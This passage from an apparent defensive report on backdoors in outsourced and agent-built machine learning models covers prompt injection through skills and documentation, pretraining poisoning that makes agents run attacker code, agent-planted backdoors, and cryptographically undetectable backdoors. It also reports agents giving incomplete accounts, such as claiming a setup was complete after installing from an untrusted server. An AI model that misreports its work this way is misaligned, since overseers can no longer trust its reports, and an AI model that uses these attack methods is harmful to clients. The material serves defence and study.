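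2. **Test the deployed artefact.** The test should use the final file with the production compiler, precision, optimizations and type of chip. It should include full batches as well as single requests. With a hosted endpoint, the client has to ask the provider which settings the live service uses.

3. **Compare its outputs with the original's.** Comparing the models' numerical scores is more sensitive than comparing predicted classes. Subnet replacement, for example, removes a working channel, so it should shift the scores on ordinary images even if few predictions change. Quantization shifts them too, so the client should also compare the weights.

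4. **Repeat the comparison on live requests.** Backdoors that enter or become active during conversion or compilation leave the original model unresponsive to the trigger, or nearly so. If the client reruns a sample of live requests on the original, a triggered request should stand out as a disagreement. At 99.9% agreement, 10,000 requests would produce about ten disagreements to review. Quantized models would produce more. None of the attack papers tested this defence, and it fails if the original has the same backdoor.

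5. **Check batch isolation.** If strangers' requests share a batch, the client should ask for a non-interference proof for every input size in use. Otherwise, the provider could process the client's requests separately.

6. **Sign the files.** Signing software calculates a short fingerprint of a file and locks it with a private key. If anyone changes even one weight, the fingerprint no longer matches, and an attacker without the key cannot make a valid replacement. The server should verify the signature each time it loads the model. The client should sign the original, the converted and compiled versions, and the container, and keep the key away from the machines that build them.

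7. **Gate each retraining.** Training can remain automatic, but a named person should approve the new model before it replaces the old one. They should see where the new examples came from and how many each contributor has supplied in total. They should also see the results on a fixed test set that never takes in new data, and a sample of cases on which the old and new models disagree. The old version should stay available in case the new one has to be withdrawn.

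A signature proves only that a file has not changed since someone signed it. If the file already had a backdoor, it will still pass the signature check. Signing also does not stop Qi and colleagues' attack on the loading process, so the client still has to test the running model and keep the server secure.

The retraining gate takes the most work because every retrained model needs a review. Monthly retraining means twelve reviews a year, and a tired reviewer may start approving models without checking them. If the data change slowly, it is safer to retrain every three months and review each model properly.

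## When a language-model agent builds the model

An agent, meaning a large language model connected to software that runs its commands, can now do the job of an AutoML pipeline. It writes code, runs it, reads the result and decides what to try next. Given a dataset and a goal, it can read documentation, write training code, install packages, download pretrained models, tune settings and submit predictions.

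*Towards Persistent Case-Based Memory for Autonomous Data Science* (2026) notes that conventional AutoML excels within a predefined search space but cannot write a whole pipeline. Because an agent can, the client can no longer compare the result with a declared list of permitted operations. The agent also reads text and downloads files from strangers, which gives attackers new ways to interfere.

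### A current system

*Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that builds models for competitions on Kaggle, a website where people try to make the best predictions from a dataset. One task was to predict whether a Reddit comment broke a given rule, using 2,029 labelled examples.

The agent wrote a short Python script that downloads e5-large-v2, a public pretrained model that turns text into lists of numbers. The script uses these numbers to measure how closely each comment resembles the rule and some examples, then trains a simple classifier on the results. Because the real test includes rules missing from the training data, the script checks the classifier's accuracy by holding out one rule at a time.

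A second agent reads top solutions and write-ups from 148 other competitions and condenses them into skills, which are instruction files that the model-building agent opens when they seem relevant. Across 12 test tasks, these skills raised the model-building agent's normalized score by 124%.

Such systems have improved quickly. MLE-bench, a standard test, consists of 75 Kaggle competitions. According to Jin and colleagues, the best system earned a medal in 17% of them in late 2024 and in over 60% in early 2026. *Pro$^2$ Agent* (2026) reports 70.7% with a 24-hour limit and 76.0% with a 48-hour limit, from one run each. These scores may be inflated because some agents can search the web for winning solutions to the competition they are working on. The MLE-bench leaderboard has paused new submissions, partly because of such concerns.

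### How many people use them

Programmers use agents routinely. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 90% of the more than 15,000 professional developers surveyed used coding agents at work at least weekly. Python developers in the same survey estimated that agents wrote about half of their code, according to JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026). But roughly 90% of the respondents were software developers, so the survey is weak evidence about model building.

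Probabl, which sells data science software, found in *Which AI agents are data scientists* that monthly downloads of agent tools for model training rose from about 1,500 in March 2025 to 19 million in July 2026. The fastest-growing of these tools was google-adk, a toolkit for building agents of any kind, so the total overstates their use in model training. Probabl knows of no agent that can run a complete data science project and produce results people can trust.

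Researchers outside computing have been slower to adopt agents. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 social scientists in February and March 2026 and found that 20% used agents that write and run analysis code. None of these sources counted the deployed models that agents have built.

### Instructions hidden in what the agent reads

Language models cannot reliably distinguish instructions from data. *Skill-Inject* (2026) explains that an attacker can exploit this through prompt injection, which means putting instructions in a web page, email or other content that an agent will read. A model-building agent might find such instructions in a dataset's description, a package's documentation or another competitor's write-up.

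The evidence comes from general coding agents. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) cites an experiment by Qu and colleagues in which openly malicious instructions never worked against strong defences. The same attack worked 11.6% to 33.5% of the time when the researchers hid it in documentation that the agent reused.

Agents trust some sources more than others. Bagmar and Saraf tested nine combinations of a language model and a harness, the software that runs the model's commands and controls its permissions. In every run, all nine refused to install an unfamiliar package recommended in an error message. They were much less suspicious of a project's own files, so a client should worry most about material that looks official.

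Skills deserve particular care because an agent may reuse the same skill file in many jobs. *Trust Me, Import This* (2026) shows that a malicious skill can steer a coding agent's choice of packages. Jin and colleagues' system records the source passages behind each piece of advice, which would help a reviewer trace bad advice, but they did not test the system against planted advice.

### Packages the agent installs

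A package can run code as soon as the agent installs it, often with the same access to files and passwords as the person who started the agent. In a model-building job, that code could alter the training data or the finished weights.

Bagmar and Saraf asked agents to set up ordinary software projects that contained a bad dependency. They counted an attack as caught only if the agent avoided or flagged it before installing anything. The table shows how many of the nine combinations caught the attack in at least 90% of runs.

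| Problem | Combinations that reliably caught it |
|---|---|
| Obvious misspelling of a package name | 9 |
| Plausible variant of a real name | 5 |
| Untrusted external server named in the instructions | 3 |
| Untrusted server named in the list of requirements | 1 |
| Version with a known security flaw | 0 |

In the tests with misleading names, the agent installed the wrong package 91 times. In 68 of those cases it flagged the problem after installation, when the package's code could already have run.

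Whether an agent caught an untrusted server depended on both the language model and the harness, so a better model did not guarantee safety. With Claude Code as the harness, Claude Opus 4.8 caught an untrusted server on the local machine in all 10 runs. With Copilot CLI, the same model caught it in only 9 of 30. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the opposite result with an external server, catching it in every Copilot CLI run and no Claude Code run. A client should therefore ask which model and harness the provider uses.

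These experiments measured installations, not damage to a model, and none of the agents was building a model. But attackers have targeted machine learning packages. Besides the PyTorch hijack, Bagmar and Saraf describe an attack on Ultralytics, a library with 8.9 million downloads a month that is behind many YOLO object detectors. The attackers used a supposed documentation change to release versions that mined cryptocurrency. The attack did not depend on agents, but an agent that installed one of those versions would also have been exposed.

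Agents also create a risk by inventing package names. *Trust Me, Import This* cites research on attackers who could register a package under a name that language models often invent, then wait for an agent to install it.

Telling the agent to be careful helps only with the problem the instruction mentions. Instructions about package names and sources did nothing to stop agents from installing a vulnerable version. When Bagmar and Saraf told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to check package versions against known flaws, it refused a vulnerable one in all ten runs, compared with two of ten without the instruction.

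They recommend a separate program that checks every package's name, source and version before installation, and found that this closed most of the gap. *YUL* (2026) checks versions earlier, when the agent writes a dependency into the project's files.

### Pretrained models the agent selects

An agent often builds on someone else's model. *MLE-STAR* (2025) describes an agent that searches the web for suitable models, writes code to try each of them and combines the best. *MLE-STAR* uses search because language models tend to suggest outdated models from memory. The search finds newer models, but it also lets strangers influence which models the agent considers.

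The Reddit script leaves the weights of e5-large-v2 unchanged and trains only a small classifier on top. Gu and colleagues found that a backdoor in a traffic-sign model survived this kind of partial retraining. Nothing suggests that e5-large-v2 has a backdoor, but if it did, the backdoor would remain after the script ran.

Parts of a model other than its weights also need checking. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) studies backdoors in the template that formats conversations for a language model. None of these papers tested whether a model-building agent would choose a backdoored model over a clean one. The client can avoid relying on the agent's judgement by giving it a list of approved models, each fixed to an exact version.

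### A compromised model behind the agent

The language model that runs the agent could have a backdoor. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text, after poisoning up to 0.1% of it. They then used clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make an agent download and run an attacker's program when a file path contained a particular company's name.

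For the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, this happened at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts. The rate was 51.9% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 13.1% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model. On an ordinary command-line test, the poisoned models never produced the malicious command and performed about as well as clean ones.

Counting any success in 32 tries makes the backdoor look more reliable than it is on a single try. If every prompt had the same 8% chance per try, the result would be nearly the same:

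$$1 - (1 - 0.08)^{32} \approx 93\%$$

Even an 8% success rate could be enough in a long job where the agent encounters the trigger repeatedly. Success rose with model size, but the largest model was still tiny by current standards, and the agents did general command-line tasks, so applying these rates to a commercial model-building agent would be a guess.

A client can limit the damage from a backdoor without finding it. If the client runs the agent in an isolated environment that can reach only approved addresses, the agent cannot download the attacker's program from any other address.

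### AutoBackdoor

An agent can also carry out the attack. For research, Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AutoBackdoor*, asked a language-model agent to plant backdoors in other language models. The agent designed a trigger phrase, wrote and revised the poisoned examples, and started the fine-tuning.

The backdoor made the model recommend a particular restaurant chain in one test and falsely describe the chain as a famous AI company in another. The researchers mixed 10 to 200 poisoned examples with 1,000 clean ones. The table shows how the attack success rate (ASR) changed between the smallest and largest numbers of poisoned examples.

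| Target model | Biased recommendation, 10 → 200 examples | False claim, 10 → 200 examples |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1, 8 billion parameters | 60.7% → 96.3% | 25.5% → 98.3% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 46.3% → 94.2% | 60.8% → 100% |
| Qwen-2.5, 7 billion | 30.8% → 94.7% | 13.1% → 63.1% |

The recommendation attack also worked on GPT-4o 99.9% of the time with 200 examples, although the researchers had to upload the data to the fine-tuning service by hand. In a harder test, attempts to make a model write favourable reviews of scientific papers succeeded only 56% of the time, even when half the data was poisoned.

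Backdoors made by hand worked about as often as the agent's. On LLaMA-3.1, four hand-made versions of the recommendation attack had success rates of 94.7% to 98.7% with 200 examples. Li and colleagues also claim that the agent's backdoors were harder to remove, but this was consistently true for only one of the four removal methods they tested.

The main difference is the effort required. One complete attack with 100 poisoned examples took about 21 minutes and cost $0.02 in language-model fees and roughly $0.30 in GPU time. The poisoned text was also more natural. When screening the recommendation data, GPT-4 flagged only 5–8% of the agent's examples but nearly all of those from two simple BadNets-style attacks.

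A data contributor therefore needs less skill than before to write convincing poisoned examples, and a client should not expect to spot them by reading samples. Limiting how much each contributor can add is still useful, because 200 poisoned examples added to 1,000 clean ones make up a sixth of the data.

In AutoBackdoor, the researchers told the agent to plant backdoors, so the results are not evidence that ordinary agents do this. Researchers use sabotage evaluations to test whether agents would undermine a task without the user's knowledge.

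### Code and logs are useful only if someone reads them

One clear advantage of an agent over a closed search is that it can leave a readable record. Anyone who knows Python can see from the Reddit script which pretrained model it downloads and how it tests the classifier. A full log would also list the packages the agent installed and the commands it ran.

The agent's log may be too long to read. *MLExpert* (2026) allows its agent up to 3,000 steps and 12 hours per task. At ten seconds a step, a reviewer would need more than eight hours to read all 3,000. Careful reading is also unreliable, since most reviewers who looked for hidden branches in network code missed them.

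Teams are also giving agents more freedom. Amplify Partners' *The 2026 AI Engineering Report* (2026) found that among teams using agents, the share that let agents write data rose from 52% to 89% in a year. Some harnesses can run every command without human approval.

The agent's own summary cannot replace the log. In one of Bagmar and Saraf's tests, an agent installed a package from an untrusted server and reported that the setup was complete. Another installed a package with a misspelled name and didn't list the checks it had skipped until the researchers asked.

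A client can make the review manageable by asking for the final training script and a list of every package, pretrained model and outside dataset it uses, with exact versions and sources. After reviewing these, the client can retrain the model by running the script in a fresh environment that contains only approved items. This discards any changes that a bad package or a compromised agent made directly to the original model's weights, but the new model can still contain a backdoor that comes from the training data or an approved pretrained model.

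Rerunning the script is often practical. Three quarters of the top human-written solutions that Jin and colleagues collected ran in about 25 minutes or less. But if the provider withholds the script and logs, the client can see no more than it could with a closed search.

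## Testing a delivered model, and what tests cannot rule out

Testing a finished model on withheld data gives a fair estimate of its accuracy but will almost never reveal a backdoor, because the data would have to contain the trigger by chance.

Suppose the trigger occurs naturally in one of every million inputs. The probability that 10,000 randomly chosen test inputs include it at least once is

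$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{10{,}000} \approx 0.01$$

The client would need to test about three million labelled inputs for a 95% chance of including the trigger at least once. Even then, a model with 94% accuracy would make about 180,000 ordinary errors on those inputs, and the error caused by the trigger would not stand out among them.

An attacker can also choose a trigger that practically never occurs naturally. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical dishonest provider that builds a bank's loan model. The provider then sells applicants a "profile-cleaning" service, which tells them how to change the last few digits of the requested amount so that the model approves the loan.

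Tests for backdoors therefore look for their side effects instead of waiting for the trigger to appear. Each test depends on an assumption about how backdoors work.

### Three tests and their assumptions

Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct the trigger by searching, for each class, for the smallest change that makes the model assign images from other classes to that class. A backdoor gives the model a shortcut to the target class, so the change needed for that class should be unusually small. Neural Cleanse scores each class by how far the size of its change is from the median, divided by the typical deviation, and flags any class that scores above 2. If most classes need a change of about 100 pixels, give or take 10, a class that needs only 30 scores about 7.

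This method assumes that one small trigger works on all images. It also needs gradients, so in practice the client must have the weights.

STRIP checks individual inputs while the model is running. It blends an incoming image with clean images and watches the predictions. An ordinary image loses its distinctive features in the blend, so the model becomes unsure. If the image contains a strong trigger, the model may keep predicting the target class with confidence. STRIP measures the uncertainty as entropy:

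$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the model gives to class $i$. If it gives four classes 25% each, the entropy is 2 bits. If it gives one class 97% and the other three 1% each, the entropy is 0.24 bits, and STRIP would treat the input as suspicious. The method assumes that the trigger still works after blending. It needs only the model's predicted probabilities, so a client can use it with a hosted endpoint that returns them.

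Fine-Pruning tries to disable a backdoor without first establishing that there is one. It assumes that the backdoor uses neurons that ordinary inputs rarely activate. The client removes those neurons, then fine-tunes the model on clean data in case an attacker who expected pruning put the backdoor in neurons that ordinary inputs also activate.

### How the tests did against EVAS

In *Neural Architectural Backdoors*, Pang and colleagues tested all three methods on EVAS, their attack that searches for a vulnerable architecture. For STRIP, their table gives the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen triggered input as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

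| Dataset | Neural Cleanse score (flagged above 2) | STRIP AUC | Attack success rate, before → after Fine-Pruning | Clean accuracy, before → after Fine-Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.90 | 0.49 | 81.5% → 72.6% | 94.3% → 90.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 61.0% → 54.6% | 71.5% → 64.9% |
| ImageNet16 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 55.8% → 32.6% | 45.9% → 40.3% |

EVAS computes a new trigger for each image, which violates Neural Cleanse's assumption that one trigger works across many images. Using per-image triggers also explains the STRIP results, because a trigger made for one image has little effect once that image is blended with another.

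Pang and colleagues conclude that Fine-Pruning had a limited effect on EVAS, and less than on ResNet18. The CIFAR-100 results support this, but on CIFAR-10 the attack success rate fell by about 9 points for both architectures. On ImageNet16, it fell by 23 points for EVAS and 15 for ResNet18.

These results are weaker evidence against the detectors than they appear, because EVAS plants no shortcut for them to detect. But a vulnerable model still passes the client's tests.

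### Detection results from TrojAI

The broadest set of detection results comes from TrojAI, the US intelligence community's research programme on backdoors. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), summarizes these results. Research teams submitted detectors, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran them on models the teams had not seen, some clean and some with backdoors in their weights.

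The teams settled on two approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in the weights without running the model. It is fast, but works best on small models and when the tester has similar models for comparison. Trigger inversion reconstructs a trigger, as Neural Cleanse does. It takes more computation but was arguably more successful, especially as the models got larger.

The table shows the best AUC that Reese and colleagues list for trigger inversion in some of the rounds. Here the detector ranks whole models rather than inputs.

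| Models tested | Date of round | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | June 2020 | 0.91 |
| Image classifiers | February 2021 | 0.93 |
| Text sentiment classifiers | March 2021 | 0.95 |
| Image classifiers | September 2022 | 0.86 |
| Object detectors | February 2023 | 0.93 |
| Game-playing agents | August 2023 | 1.00 |
| Detectors of malicious network traffic | February 2024 | 0.71 |
| Language models | April 2024 | 1.00 |

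The choice of detector mattered a great deal. In the February 2021 round, one team scored 0.93 and another 0.61.

A client should expect worse results than the best teams achieved. The teams usually received clean and backdoored sample models from each round and tuned their detectors to them. When the evaluators tested detectors from three early image rounds on models from the other two, many did well only on the round they were built for. Detectors were also very sensitive to the learning rate and number of epochs used to train the models. An AutoML client has one model, possibly with an architecture that nobody else uses, and no labelled collection of models to tune a detector on.

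Weaker backdoors can also be harder to find. The evaluators tested detectors on models whose triggers worked less reliably than the rounds required. For question-answering models, the detectors' AUC usually fell by less than 0.05. For language models, four detectors that had scored a perfect 1.00 now varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. The evaluators had only 12 of these weaker language models, so the exact figures mean little. A weaker backdoor can still serve an attacker who can try repeatedly, such as a fraudster submitting many loan applications.

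Natural backdoors in clean models can also cause false alarms. For example, a detector may flag a model that has learned to recognize cows by the grass they usually stand on.

Suppose a detector catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones, and that one delivered model in 100 has a backdoor. Out of 1,000 models, it would flag nine of the ten with backdoors and 99 of the 990 without:

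$$\frac{9}{9 + 99} \approx 8\%$$

A flag would therefore be a reason to investigate, not proof of an attack. A pass would be more informative, since only one of the 892 models that passed would have a backdoor. But this assumes that attackers don't adapt. A dishonest provider can run the same public detectors before delivery and keep changing the backdoor until the model passes.

TrojAI's coverage also has gaps that matter for AutoML. Its rounds took place between 2020 and 2024, although the report came out in January 2026. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that more work is needed on agents and on models above about seven billion parameters. They leave out architectural backdoors because a buyer can compare a delivered network with a well-known published design, although the survey by Childress and colleagues described the programme as turning to these backdoors in 2024. A client whose architecture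 came from an automated search cannot make that comparison.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better detectors may close some of these gaps, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that they cannot close all of them. Like modern encryption, their proofs rely on the assumption that certain mathematical problems take too long to solve.

They define a backdoor as a pair of algorithms. One trains a model $\tilde h$ and also produces a secret key. The other uses the key to change any input $x$ slightly, so that the model gives a different answer. Whether the backdoor is undetectable depends on what the tester can see:

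- A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the model from an honest one by sending it inputs and reading the answers.
- It is white-box undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish them even with the full architecture and all the weights.

"Efficient" means that the test's running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. For a white-box test $A$ that outputs 1 when it suspects a backdoor, the condition is

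$$\big|\Pr[A(\tilde h) = 1] - \Pr[A(h) = 1]\big| \le \varepsilon$$

Here $h$ is an honestly trained model and $\varepsilon$ is negligible, meaning it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial. If a test flags 5% of honest models, it also flags almost exactly 5% of backdoored ones, so its result doesn't help tell them apart.

### The digital-signature backdoor

The black-box construction works on any classifier and uses digital signatures, like those that protect model files. Anyone with the public key can check a signature, but the key doesn't help them forge one.

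The attacker treats part of each input as a message $m$ and the rest, such as the low-order digits of several numbers, as a possible signature $z$. A signature checker runs beside the original classifier $h$. For a classifier with two answers, $+1$ and $-1$, the result is

$$\tilde h(m, z) = \begin{cases} -h(m, z) & \text{if } z \text{ is a valid signature of } m \\ h(m, z) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

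To activate the backdoor, the attacker replaces $z$ with a valid signature. A tester without the private key cannot find any input on which $\tilde h$ and $h$ differ. If one random input in $2^{128}$ had a valid signature, a trillion random tests would have about a $3 \times 10^{-27}$ chance of finding one.

This construction needs only one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and which most of cryptography already depends on. The backdoor is also non-replicable, meaning that someone who sees several triggered inputs still cannot make a new one, because each message needs its own signature.

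The proof does not cover a client who can read the model. The signature checker is an extra component, much like a hidden branch, and Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to disguise it. But they show that some signature checkers fit into a network only four layers deep, so an attacker could add one to a large model with little overhead.

Fine-tuning may not remove a backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can rewrite any neural network, with one extra layer and a modest increase in size, so that gradient descent never changes its weights. But a client who fine-tuned this network and saw that no weight had changed would have good reason to reject it.

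### The random-feature backdoor

The white-box construction applies to a simpler kind of model called a random Fourier feature network. It has one hidden layer of random numbers that training never changes, and learns only the output weights $w_i$:

$$h(x) = \text{sign}\Big(\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(g_i \cdot x + b_i)\big)\Big)$$

An honest trainer draws each list of numbers $g_i$ from a normal distribution. The attacker draws them from a slightly different distribution with a hidden pattern. For a secret key $k$, every product $g_i \cdot k$ is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding $k$ to the input therefore shifts every cosine by half a cycle:

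$$\cos(\theta + \pi) = -\cos\theta$$

Every term in the sum changes sign, so the answer does too. The key changes the input only slightly and works with any output weights.

Detecting the pattern would require solving a version of the learning with errors problem, which is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Cryptographers believe even quantum computers cannot solve these lattice problems efficiently. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for a network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. It relies instead on the assumption that a sparse pattern hidden in random data is hard to find.

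The attacker follows the agreed training algorithm on the client's data and tampers only with the random numbers. Unlike the signature backdoor, the resulting backdoor is easy to copy, because anyone who obtains an input before and after the attacker has changed it can subtract one from the other to get the key.

### Hiding a backdoor even from unlimited computing power

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, July 2026) extended white-box undetectability to deep networks and strengthened it. Someone with enough computing power could detect the earlier backdoor, but the new one is statistically undetectable. Honest and backdoored models have nearly the same probability distribution, so no amount of computing can reliably distinguish them.

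The network has to meet three conditions:

- Its first layer multiplies the input by a fixed matrix of random normal numbers, turning $n$ input numbers into a smaller number $m$.
- The remaining layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, such as pixel values.

The attacker picks a secret list $z$ of $n$ numbers, each $+1$ or $-1$, then draws each row $a$ of the matrix at random from rows for which $a \cdot z$ is almost zero. Adding $z$ to an input therefore has almost no effect on the first layer's output or on anything after it.

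For example, take the row $a = (0.7,\ 1.2,\ -0.4,\ 0.9)$ and the secret $z = (1, -1, 1, 1)$, for which $a \cdot z = 0$. The input $(3, 5, 2, 4)$ gives 10.9. Adding $z$ changes the input to $(4, 4, 3, 5)$, which also gives 10.9.

A random matrix generated honestly also has lists like $z$, so their existence does not prove tampering. The attacker has an advantage because they already know one. Under standard assumptions about lattice problems, it is infeasible to find one from the matrix alone, or to find any other pair of inputs whose outputs are nearly as close.

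This attack lets an attacker change an input a lot while barely changing the model's output, unlike the attacks described so far, in which a small sticker on a stop sign could make the model classify it as a speed limit sign. This could help someone get an altered image past a system meant to detect the change. In a small demonstration on pictures of clothing, a network's outputs for an ankle boot and its altered version were much closer than its outputs for two different boots.

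Bogdanov and colleagues also measure how much the secret helps by comparing the closest outputs it makes possible with the closest an efficient attacker could achieve without it. The advantage grows roughly as $2^{n/m}$. By contrast, they point out that an attacker without the key can do better than the 2022 random-feature backdoor by ordinary means, so that backdoor gives its owner no real advantage.

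"Undetectable" does not mean that the two distributions are identical. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the distance between them is $\sqrt{m/n}$. If the first layer compresses 10,000 numbers to 100, this is 0.1. With equal numbers of honest and backdoored models, the best possible test would be right about 55% of the time:

$$\frac{1 + 0.1}{2} = 0.55$$

### What the theorems do not show

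Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can detect certain backdoors in classifiers. They summarize their results by saying that detecting backdoors is impossible, which is true only in the sense that no efficient test catches every backdoor. The TrojAI detectors found many ordinary ones, and an attacker who poisons training data may leave traces that a cryptographic construction avoids.

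The white-box results also cover only some kinds of network. The 2022 constructions have one hidden layer, and the 2026 construction needs a first layer that stays random. Most image classifiers, including those that DARTS produces, have a trained first layer. Bogdanov and colleagues mention a 2024 extension to a wider class of networks and language models, but it is impractical because even its models without a backdoor must contain deliberately scrambled circuits.

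The theorems do not rule out removing an undetectable backdoor, and the random-feature backdoors are simple to remove. The client can replace the provider's random numbers with their own and retrain the layers that follow. In a random Fourier feature network, only the output weights need refitting. Any key the provider had then stops working, though the client never finds out whether there was a backdoor.

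### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A client who cannot replace the suspect part can try to change how the model answers. One option is smoothing, which averages the model's answers over many copies of an input, each with different random noise added. In the loan example, adding up to $500 of noise to the requested amount would scramble a trigger in its last two digits.

In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a smoothed model gives nearly the same output for any two inputs that are close relative to the noise. But the client has to guess the trigger's size. An attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger, and more noise makes the model less accurate.

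*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) points out another weakness of smoothing, which is that it makes nearby answers agree but does not make them correct. An attacker who wants the wrong answer for one particular person can make the model wrong for every input close to that person's, and averaging those answers still gives the wrong answer.

Their alternative avoids asking about the suspicious input at all. It works out the answer from the model's answers to other, random-looking inputs. Suppose the right answer is always $f(x) = 3x$, keeping only the last two digits, and a backdoor makes the model wrong at $x = 40$. The client picks a random number, say 73, and asks about 73 and about $40 + 73 = 113$, which becomes 13:

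$$f(13) - f(73) = 39 - 19 = 20$$

This is the correct answer for 40, since $3 \times 40 = 120$. The attacker can't prepare for the two questions because each one, taken alone, is a random number. If the model is wrong on 1% of inputs, a pair of questions gives a wrong result at most about 2% of the time. Repeating this with 15 random numbers and taking the most common result cuts the chance of error to below one in a billion.

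The method needs only the model's answers, so it would work through a hosted endpoint. But it depends on knowing that the correct answers follow a simple pattern. Goldwasser and colleagues prove their 2024 results for data whose true labels are close to a linear function, a polynomial or a "Fourier-heavy" function, a class that includes shallow decision trees. They also prove that no such method can work for every kind of data. A loan decision that depends on a few columns might be simple enough, but nobody knows a comparable rule for recognizing a stop sign in a photograph. The paper is also theoretical, so its value for commercial models is unproven.

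Other methods alter the weights, as Fine-Pruning does. Reese and colleagues describe Selective Amnesia, which retrains the model on clean inputs with random labels until this erases both its real task and the backdoor, then restores the real task by training on a small set of correctly labelled examples. ETF-FT replaces the last layer with a fixed symmetric pattern and fine-tunes the rest.

TrojAI scored removal methods by a measure called fidelity:

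$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{\text{ASR before} - \text{ASR after}}{\text{ASR before}} \times \frac{\text{accuracy after}}{\text{accuracy before}}$$

A perfect method scores 1. By this formula, Fine-Pruning scores only about 0.11 against EVAS on CIFAR-10 and 0.37 on ImageNet16.

The best method Reese and colleagues describe for image classifiers corrects the model's internal values as it runs. It scored 0.94 or 0.97 (they give both figures), while simple weight pruning scored 0.52. But the correction method had learned from 288 traffic-sign networks, half of them with known backdoors, and few clients have such a collection.

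Results on language models were poor. The top score on a leaderboard from late 2024 was 0.52, and an entry called "trojai-example", apparently the organizers' sample program, scored 0.45. A method that does nothing still scores above zero, because the average includes clean models, which it leaves intact. Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is still an unsolved problem, and that a defender cannot be certain a treated model is clean.

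### Which tests to run

The right tests depend on what the provider delivers.

| What the client has | Tests to run | What could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted endpoint | Accuracy on withheld data, overall and by class; STRIP, if the endpoint returns probabilities; smoothing for numerical inputs | Most backdoors with a rare trigger, including the signature backdoor |
| Trained weights | The same tests; at least two trigger-inversion tools; weight analysis, if similar models are available; pruning and fine-tuning, followed by another accuracy test | Triggers that vary with the input, weak triggers, and backdoors that the attacker has tuned against the same tools |
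| Architecture, with or without hyperparameters | Inspection of the graph; training from scratch, then all the tests for trained weights | A well-disguised branch, or an architecture that is unusually easy to attack |

STRIP suits images better than tables because it blends inputs together. A blend of two photographs is still a picture, but a blend of two loan applications may contain a combination of values that no applicant could have. A client with tabular data would do better to compare the model's live decisions with those of an independent model.

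A client who has the weights should first check that the detector works on this kind of model. They can train two small models with the delivered architecture, one on clean data and one with a known trigger, and run the detector on both. TrojAI's later rounds sometimes gave teams only one clean and one backdoored model. If the detector cannot tell the two apart, its result on the delivered model is worthless. The client should repeat the test with a trigger that works only half the time, because triggers that work reliably are the easiest to find.

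If the detector flags the delivered model, the client should try the reconstructed trigger on new images. A small pattern that sends nearly every image to one class is a serious fault, whether the provider planted it or the model learned it by accident, and the client should reject or retrain the model. If the pattern works on only a few images, the flag may be a false alarm, and the client can run the same detector on an honestly trained model for comparison.

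The client should also ask whether any layer contains random numbers that training never changed. If so, the client should replace them with newly drawn ones and retrain the layers that follow, even if no detector has found a backdoor.

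## Checking the training run instead of the model

No efficient test can find certain backdoors in a finished model. But a trainer who plants one usually has to depart from the agreed procedure, and a client can check for this without knowing anything about the trigger.

A trainer can also weaken tests that do work on finished models. Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, planted the kind of backdoor Neural Cleanse was designed to find, but lowered the learning rate on the poisoned data. When the rate was a hundredth of normal, Neural Cleanse missed half of the backdoored models.

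### What a trainer can change besides the data

One target is the code that computes the loss. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, changed only this code. Whenever it receives a batch, it makes triggered copies of the images in memory, labels them with the target class $t$ and adds their loss to the real one:

$$\ell_{\text{total}} = \alpha_0\,\ell(f(x),\,y) + \alpha_1\,\ell(f(x'),\,t)$$

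The attacker may never see the client's data or model, so they cannot choose the balance between the two terms in advance. Instead, the code computes this balance during training from the gradients of both tasks. A ResNet-18 trained this way on ImageNet scored 65.3% on clean images, the same as one trained without the backdoor, and the trigger worked 99% of the time.

The triggered images never enter the stored dataset, so inspecting the dataset won't reveal them. The attacker could be the provider or someone who contributes code to a training library. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that the tests in three popular libraries checked the shape of the loss but not its value. The attack slows training, but a client would notice only if they knew how long training should take.

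A trainer can also plant a backdoor with unaltered images and correct labels, by choosing which images the model sees together. Each training step depends on the combined gradient of a batch, and two very different batches can have similar gradients. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) computed the gradient of a poisoned batch $\hat{X}$, then searched the real training data for a batch $X_i$ that would have nearly the same effect:

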